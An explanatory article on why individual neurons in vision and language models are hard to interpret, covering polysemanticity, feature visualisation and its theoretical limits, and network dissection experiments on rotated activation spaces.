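# Why the neurons of vision and language models are hard to interpret

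## Neurons, training, and what it means to interpret a unit

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives, and this activation varies with the network's input. Engineers choose how many neurons a network has and how they connect, but not what each neuron represents. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and how they use it. Much of the early work examined neurons one at a time. Some turned out to have a simple description, such as "responds to curved edges", but no one has found a simple description for many others.

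### What a neuron computes

The arithmetic has changed little since Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set it out. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and a bias of −0.1. On the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the total is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total drops to −0.5 and the activation is zero. The weights and the bias stay fixed once training ends. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers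 would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article on visualising such networks, represents a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is a detector that the network runs at every position. Strictly, each cell of the cube is a neuron, but researchers often treat a whole channel as one unit because its cells share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image they cover. For example, "neuron 379 of layer 3b" in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, is a whole channel.

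Language models today are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream: the sum of the token's initial encoding and the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each block of the network contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their results back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the MLP's contribution as

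$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one token and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Each row of $W_1$, with its entry in $b_1$, holds the weights and bias of one neuron. The matching column of $W_2$ is the list of numbers that this neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. "A neuron in a language model" normally means one of these. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Many current models use a gated variant, in which each activation is a product of two terms, but there is still one number per neuron.

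### How training gives the inner units their roles

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. Rumelhart and his co-authors used half the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which measures how strongly each weight affects the loss. A forward pass computes the activations and the loss, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output down, to get the derivatives. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, and the procedure repeats many times.

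Only the outputs have desired values; the states of the units in between are "not specified by the task", as the 1986 paper puts it. In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to complete facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship such as "has aunt", it had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the encoding did not mark nationality or generation. These units fed into a layer of only six units. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. These distinctions were useful for reducing the error. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

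That network was small, though, and Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight slightly after each step so that the surviving weights would be easier to interpret. More surprisingly, large networks can develop interpretable neurons even when nobody trains them to be interpretable. InceptionV1 learns to sort photographs into categories, yet it contains neurons that respond to curves, which are many steps removed from those categories. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found this surprising because training contains "no explicit incentive" for meaningful neurons. Barez and colleagues make the general point that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

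Two older bodies of work had led people to expect different things of a single unit. Electrode recordings from the 1950s onwards showed that brain cells respond selectively, some to edges at one angle, which suggested that cells further along might be ever more specialised, up to one for a particular person. Jerome Lettvin mocked this idea in a 1969 lecture with a story about "grandmother cells". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) recounts how scientists came to use the term seriously, and how the idea later faded without anyone disproving it. Recordings from epilepsy patients have since revealed cells that come close to this. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, though all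 three had acted in *Rocky* films. The opposite expectation comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which contrasts local representations, where one unit stands for one entity, with distributed ones, where each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities.

A distributed code can still be interpretable. Hinton and colleagues described an active unit as representing a "microfeature" of the item, and the six-unit layer of the family-tree network fits that description. The layer represents each person as a pattern over all six units rather than with a single unit, but one of the six mainly encodes whether the person is English or Italian. A network is harder to interpret when no single unit has a stable meaning even as a microfeature.

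### Directions, concepts and features

The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a list of $n$ numbers, which is a point in the layer's $n$-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, and the value along the direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the value along (1, 0) is 3, the first neuron's activation. Each neuron is therefore one direction among infinitely many, and a network can represent an interpretable property along a direction that matches no neuron.

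There is some reason to check the neurons first in an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. No such function acts on the entries of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual entries should therefore have no special meaning, but they do stand out somewhat in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

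A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, a unit of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images made to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that the three might share. A neuron can respond to images that look quite different and still be monosemantic. For example, another unit in the same network responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between layers hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one by one. Olah and colleagues suspected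 that such neurons arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by placing them along overlapping directions.

A concept is a category or property that a person can name or learn to recognise. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, argue for defining features without reference to people, as the components of a representation that do not break down into simpler independent ones. Usage is far from settled, and Barez and co-authors nearly reverse the two words. For them, a "concept" may have no human description, and a "feature" is whatever in the model corresponds to a concept that humans can interpret.

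### What "this neuron detects curves" can mean

Cammarata and co-authors suspected that people who disagree about whether a neuron detects something are often arguing about different claims. There are at least three such claims to distinguish, each harder to establish than the last.

The easiest evidence of what a neuron detects is a resemblance among the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers run a large set of images through the network, sort them by activation and look at the top. For neuron 379 of layer 3b, these images reliably contain a curve at one orientation. But many of them are pictures of clocks, and someone who saw only those could reasonably have labelled it a clock detector. The top images also show only a small part of the neuron's behavior. It fires in just 11% of cases, and among those, the frequency of an activation level falls exponentially as the level rises.

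A stronger claim is that the neuron responds to the concept, and to little else, over its whole range. To test this, Nick Cammarata sampled images from every level of activation and sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation level. But most firing is weak, and after adjusting for how often each level occurs, most of the images labelled as curves came from cases where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They then weighted each level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, because they reasoned that strong activations matter more to later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They thought the rest came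 from mislabelled images and misfires on noisy ones. This is plausible, since tracing which earlier neurons had driven the response revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. Still, the labels leave nearly half of the neuron's output unaccounted for, and the team had chosen curve detectors partly because they are a modest step beyond edge detectors, whose existence few people dispute.

Neither claim is about how the rest of the network uses the neuron. The third and strongest claim is that changing the neuron changes the network's behaviour in the way the concept predicts. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or its average. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a neuron in an image classifier robustly and uniquely detects dogs, removing it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. A neuron could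 pass every test of selectivity and still fail this one, because some neurons can be removed without any loss in performance. However, a failed ablation test is hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information, and the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others the experimenter disturbs with it.

The word "causal" causes some confusion here because it can refer to the link from image to neuron or the link from neuron to output. When Cammarata's team claim causality for their curve detectors, they mean the first link. They claim that the curve itself drives the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves, such as a clock face. Ablation tests the second link, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the other.

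Barez and co-authors match a neuron to a concept only if the neuron responds selectively to that concept and affects the model's output. Their example is a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. They apply the same two requirements to polysemanticity, defining a neuron as polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts, each with its own inputs and token positions, and interventions on those activations influence the behaviour associated with both.

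This is stricter than the older usage. Räuker and colleagues, for instance, count a neuron as polysemantic if several unrelated features activate it. Under the 2026 definition, the cat-and-car neuron qualifies only if intervening on it changes how the network handles both cats and cars. A neuron that fires for both but affects only one would not count, even though its top images would be just as puzzling. The definition is looser in another respect, because its formal wording requires the two concepts to be distinct, not unrelated. Beagles and terriers are distinct, so a neuron for dogs in general would count as polysemantic under that wording. The surrounding text refers to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective", which is presumably the intended reading, but it makes the definition depend on human judgement again.

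## Feature visualisation: how it works and where it misleads

Clocks ranked high for neuron 379 because clocks contain curves. Ranking photographs doesn't easily show whether a neuron responds to the clock or the curve, because the ranking is limited to combinations that occur in the dataset. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, optimises an image to strongly activate a chosen unit. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) turned it into a practical procedure for InceptionV1, and many later methods are modifications of that procedure.

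### Climbing the gradient

Training computes how the loss changes with each weight. The same backward pass can compute how a single activation changes with each pixel. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly changes the image $x$ in the direction that raises the activation $a$, with a step size $\eta$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The neuron from the earlier example has weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and a bias of −0.1. When its total is positive, its gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. One step of size 1 along the gradient moves the inputs from (2, 1, 3) to (2.5, 0, 3.2) and raises the activation from 0.5 to 1.79. For a neuron deep in an image network, the gradient depends on every layer below it and changes as the image changes, so the program recomputes it at each step. The procedure starts from random noise, and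 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran it for 2,560 steps.

The user chooses what to maximise. It can be a single neuron, which is one cell in the cube of a layer's activations, or a whole channel summed over all positions, which tends to fill the picture with repeats of one pattern. Most of the images in the 2017 article were made by maximising a channel. The DeepDream objective maximises the sum of squares of an entire layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

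To visualise an output class, one can maximise either the class's probability or its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Maximising the logit gave better images. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability is to lower the other classes' scores, which adds nothing of the class itself to the image. The article also mentions that the conversion step may simply be hard to optimise through.

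### Noise and its remedies

In this plain form, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. With enough steps, some of what the neuron detects does appear, but the noise dominates. Part of the cause is the architecture. Many image networks have layers that move their filters several pixels at a time or merge neighbouring values, so some pixels feed into more computations than their neighbours, and the backward pass leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and his co-authors do not think this is the full explanation. They suspect that the noise is also closely linked to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them.

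Every remedy restricts the search. A frequency penalty subtracts a measure of roughness $R$ from the objective, so that the procedure maximises $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, because it shrinks high-frequency components the most. Edges are high-frequency content too, so these methods suppress them along with the noise. A filter that blurs while preserving edges helps a little.

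With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step and computes the gradient on the altered copy. Noise that depends on an exact alignment of pixels no longer activates the unit after a small shift, whereas an eye or a patch of fur still does. The 2017 recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The transformations lower the activation. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) removed the random crops and the added noise from their method. The class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs.

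A learned prior is the strongest restriction short of using real photographs. The program searches only among images that a generative model trained on photographs can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it is hard to know which parts of them come from the network under study. If a neuron responds only to fur, a generator whose training photographs always showed fur on animals may add the rest of a dog, which brings back the confusion that optimisation was supposed to remove.

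The Fourier parameterisation, which the 2017 article recommends, changes the route of the search and adds no penalty. It writes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the coefficients $z$ of the waves instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the coefficients back into an image, and the scaling factors $w$ are larger for low frequencies, which carry most of the energy in photographs. A step of a given size therefore changes the coarse structure more than the fine detail. The article also removes the correlation between colour channels, measured on the training images. These changes can affect which maximum the search reaches and how soon, but not which images are maxima. The article leaves open whether the benefit is only speed. The images were still improving when the search stopped, which suggests that the search is merely slow, but the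 parameterisation also seemed to reduce noise with every other remedy switched off.

### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image shows one way to activate a unit, and there may be others. To find them, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. Each image gets a Gram matrix $G$, which records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer is active at the same positions:

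$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

To compare two images, write each one's matrix out as a long list and scale the list to length 1. If $g_a$ is the scaled list for image $a$, the dot product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is the cosine similarity of images $a$ and $b$. The diversity term adds up these similarities over all pairs and changes the sign:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

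Four images form twelve ordered pairs, so the term is −12 if all four have the same mix of channels and approaches 0 as the overlap between their mixes disappears. The program maximises this term together with the activations. The Gram matrix sums over positions, so it describes texture and style rather than layout, and two images with the same features in different places count as nearly identical.

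For example, the diversity term helps show that unit 143 of mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1, responds mostly to fur texture. The ordinary optimised image has eyes, and all of its curved edges bend downwards, so on its own it might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but the fur texture remains. Photographs that activate the unit broadly support the fur description. One of them shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

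The diverse images for unit 9 of mixed5a, a layer near the end of the network, show several types of ball, so a label taken from one image would have been too narrow. "Balls" is still a coherent description of the unit, even though the balls do not look much alike. Diverse images do not always lead to such a description. Those for unit 55 of mixed4e, the cat-and-car neuron, show cats, foxes and cars.

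The diversity term can introduce artefacts of its own, because the pressure to make the images different can add unrelated details, such as eyes in the article's example. An eye that appears in one image of a set is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. An image without eyes that still activates the unit strongly is better evidence, because it shows that the unit does not need them. The images can also vary in unnatural ways. The article gives the example of a ball unit, whose images would ideally separate footballs clearly from golf or tennis balls, as clustering real photographs might have done.

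### Optimised images and photographs compared

The main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. The optimised image need not include a clock face around a curve unless the face itself raises the activation. This argument holds for weak regularisers but weakens as the regulariser becomes more like a model of photographs. Optimisation also shows what contributes to one very high activation, which may differ from what the unit requires to activate.

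Photographs have the advantage that researchers can sample them at every level of activation, as Cammarata's team did for the curve detector. Optimisation normally gives one extreme example, or two if it also minimises, and these can lie far outside the range of real data. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-selective brain region, the predicted response to an optimised image was about four times as strong as the response to a portrait photograph. The article warns that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

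Optimised images and photographs can each correct a misleading impression given by the other. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) paired every optimised image with the photographs that most activated the same unit in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. For one unit, the optimised image looked like gravel and the top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road. The photograph alone would have suggested a lizard detector, but a map of the activations showed that the unit responded to the patches of gravel and not to the lizard. For another unit, the optimised image misleadingly showed a crowd of people, while the photographs suggested that the unit responds to many copies of the same object, whatever the object is.

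*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that many early-layer features respond to only a few patches of an image, or just one, so even photographs are uninformative when shown whole. The paper shows the most strongly activating patches instead.

### Does the network process the images as it processes photographs?

An optimised image might activate a unit through a different path in the network than any photograph does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer because each corresponds to a known class. They reasoned that if the image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

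For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. A full comparison across the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they sampled ten classes, with ten optimised images for each.

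In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. In those layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the optimised cat image as to a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since an image of a cat can have unusual colours and still be informative. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because earlier work had described units there as responding to parts of objects, and a good cat visualisation ought to share those parts with cat photographs. To test whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no classes from the network's training set. Except in the last few layers,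 photographs of the same class in these datasets were still much more similar to each other than the optimised images were to ordinary photographs.

They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The evidence is strong for the standard method applied to class units in InceptionV1. It is less direct for units in the middle of the network, since the experiment did not include any and an image optimised for one passes through fewer layers. The scale is also less meaningful in layers where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes, so they left out a few layers.

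Passing the test would not prove much either. For example, a unit might respond to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A visualisation showing realistic cows on grass would pass easily but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### What a maximum can tell about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better optimiser could solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an input with $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualisation works perfectly and returns the true extremes:

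$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

Someone then uses these four items to predict the activation on every other input. The rule for doing so, $D$, can be anything at all. Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ in the class under consideration, the class contains another function $f'$ with the same visualisation, for which

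$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two simple functions. Suppose there is one input, and visualisation finds a minimum of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 0.8$. Both functions fit this result. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs to 1 at $x = 0.8$. The second climbs from 0 at $x = 0.2$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The visualisation also gives no way to tell whether the activation at that point is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

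This result covers arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks that minimise their training loss exactly, functions made of linear pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is smaller, at a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function can change helps only if that limit is tight enough. The function is certain to be fully recoverable only if it is constant or a straight line in a single input.

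Even when a unit computes only a weighted sum of two inputs, the images that maximise and minimise its activation may not reveal which sum it computes. One unit's activation might equal the brightness of pixel A, while another's increases as pixel B gets darker. An image with A bright and B dark maximises both, and the reverse minimises both. But an image with both pixels bright would activate the first unit fully and the second not at all. Geirhos and colleagues point out that regularisation might resolve cases like this, presumably because a penalty can discourage changes to a pixel that doesn't affect the unit.

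How much this matters depends on what a visualisation is for. If understanding a unit means predicting its activation on any input, the theorem rules out any guarantee that a visualisation will make this possible. If the aim is only to learn what activates the unit most, a perfect visualisation shows this by definition, although it may have little to do with the unit's ordinary behaviour. The theorem is also about the worst case. For any prediction rule there are units for which it fails, but the proof does not establish how often training produces them. People do predict some units' responses from visualisations better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem as long as those units happen to suit the way people interpret images.

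The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found weak support for this. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people tended to interpret a unit better when its gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of that change and the interpretability score). A second measure of linearity, based on the entire optimisation path, was not related to interpretability.

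Someone who controls a model can also change its visualisations almost arbitrarily while barely affecting its behaviour on real images, so outside auditors cannot rely on them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence, such as photographs. The method's developers had given similar advice. They end their 2017 article by calling feature visualisation a building block and write, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." Geirhos and colleagues go further in arguing that adding the top photographs does not restore the guarantee, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ nearly everywhere else.

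### Vision transformers and newer methods

Ghiasi and colleagues adapted the method to 38 vision transformers of several types. They maximised one neuron's activation summed over all patches, with a total variation penalty, random shifts and random colour changes. Neurons in the MLP layers gave recognisable images, but the keys, queries and values (the numbers that an attention layer uses to move information between patches) mostly gave high-frequency noise, especially in deep layers.

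Their explanation is crowding. In the model they studied most, the MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, while the other components have only 768 numbers each to represent perhaps as many features. Another possible reason is that keys and values, like the residual stream, have no nonlinear function acting on each entry separately. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses a single framework to visualise intermediate layers in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

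The 2017 recipe performs poorly on newer networks. Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, which had not happened with older networks. Their method, MACO, separates each wave in the image into its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its peaks fall). It fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This removes the need for a frequency penalty and reduces the random transformations to two. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images helped people predict which of two pictures would activate a class unit more, while images from the 2017 method gave no significant benefit over having no image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that if a network relies on some unnatural pattern, an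 image with the frequency content of a photograph may be unable to show it.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations in several layers are distributed like those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The references are either photographs from a class or the patches that most activate a neuron. Matching the distribution discourages repeated patterns, because a picture with thirty eyes has more strong eye activations than the references do. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen neuron. This is meant to keep out things that accompany the target, like grass behind a bird when the neuron responds to its beak.

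Researchers compared feature visualisation methods by making images for the classes of several networks and checking how often the original network assigned them to the intended class. They also checked how often CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, assigned the images to that class.

| Images | ResNet50: same network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: same network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
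|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network and ViT-L-16 is a vision transformer. The low figures in the first column are surprising, since the 2017 method raises the score of the intended class. Evidently it often raises the score of another class even more. But the figures depend on which classifier is used to judge the images. In tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised between 48% and 84% of the MACO images made for a vision transformer.

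VITAL's high scores show that its images are recognisable, but not necessarily that they are faithful. The method builds images whose activations inside the network resemble those of photographs, and the tests largely reward that resemblance. In one part of its 58-person study, participants rated how well the image for an inner neuron matched the image patches that most activate that neuron, and the method starts from patches of that kind. An image built this way could resemble the cow on grass in the example from Geirhos and colleagues. The weighting by contribution is supposed to prevent this, but its success depends on how accurately the method estimates each contribution.

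*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains this trade-off mathematically. Maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(a(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The regulariser therefore acts as a crude model of what images look like, and its biases affect the result. The most probable point of a distribution can also be unlike a typical sample from it. With 1,000 independent standard normal variables, for example, the most probable point has every variable at zero, but almost every sample is about 32 away from that point.

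They propose drawing several samples from a different distribution,

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(\beta\, a(x))$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) approximates, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. They tested it on 100 features of the image model DINOv3. These were not neurons but units that a second, sparse network had learned from DINOv3's activations. At similar activation levels, four human raters gave the images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they shared a meaning, compared with 1.92 for MACO. This is a learned prior again, with the old drawback. The authors concede that it may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model.

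*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies the method to a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers optimised the model's compressed representation of an image rather than its pixels. Without a suitable initial image, they got only high-frequency noise, so they amplified the chosen unit while the model generated a picture and then started from that picture. Even then, individual channels mostly gave muddled results. The image for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and raised the channel's activation to 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5.

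The images were clearer for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of directions. One feature consistently produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. The photographs and paintings that activated it had no object or texture in common, so it would have been hard to guess from them alone that the feature responded to a diagonal composition. There is still no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is, so the two researchers judged the images by eye and tuned the method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 sparse features.

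## What the neurons of vision models respond to

Stable Diffusion's learned directions are easier to interpret than its channels. This bears on an older disagreement about whether the neurons of an image network are any easier to interpret than other directions in activation space.

### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in a layer's activation space. Among images the network had not trained on, they found those that most activated a single neuron. They then chose a random direction $v$ and found the images with the highest value of $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for image $x$. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction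 shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012, the top images for both neurons and random directions also shared recognizable features. They concluded that the layer's whole space carries the meaning, rather than its individual neurons.

However, they judged the rows by eye and gave no score. Rows of similar digits are also easy to get because digits come in so few shapes.

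Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units against a fixed list of concepts instead. Their dataset has labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most labels mark the exact pixels that the concept covers. For each unit, a program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. The score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is the intersection over union (IoU):

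$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that the unit marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that the concept covers. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels across the dataset, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both sets. The union has 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough if the unit and the concept each covered 1,000. But it has to be fairly low, because the unit marks so few pixels. A concept that filled 5% of the images could not score much above 0.1 even if every marked pixel fell inside it. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responded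 equally to cats and cars would count as a detector of only one.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, with the most active regions highlighted. The participants decided whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions.

| Layer | Units with a description that people accepted | Human-written labels judged accurate | Automatic labels judged accurate |
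|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns cover only the units in the second column. Most of these units responded to colours in the first layer and to objects in the last. The program and the participants sometimes described the same unit differently. For example, participants described one unit as a "windows" detector, while the program chose "chequered". However, agreement about 15 top images doesn't establish that three quarters of the last layer's units each have one meaning over their whole range.

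Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions by rotating a layer. They multiplied the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, $f(x)$, by a random rotation matrix $Q$ and treated each entry of $Qf(x)$, a random weighted sum of the original activations, as a new unit. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and compute exactly the same output. The new units matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original ones. If most directions were interpretable, they should have matched about as many. Partial rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

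*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number of concepts dropped in both. It also retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for retraining without the rotation. A network can therefore lose most of its interpretable units with almost no loss of accuracy.

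The longer account also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of the best rotated unit looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset that unit overlapped less with the concept than the best original unit did. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed this.

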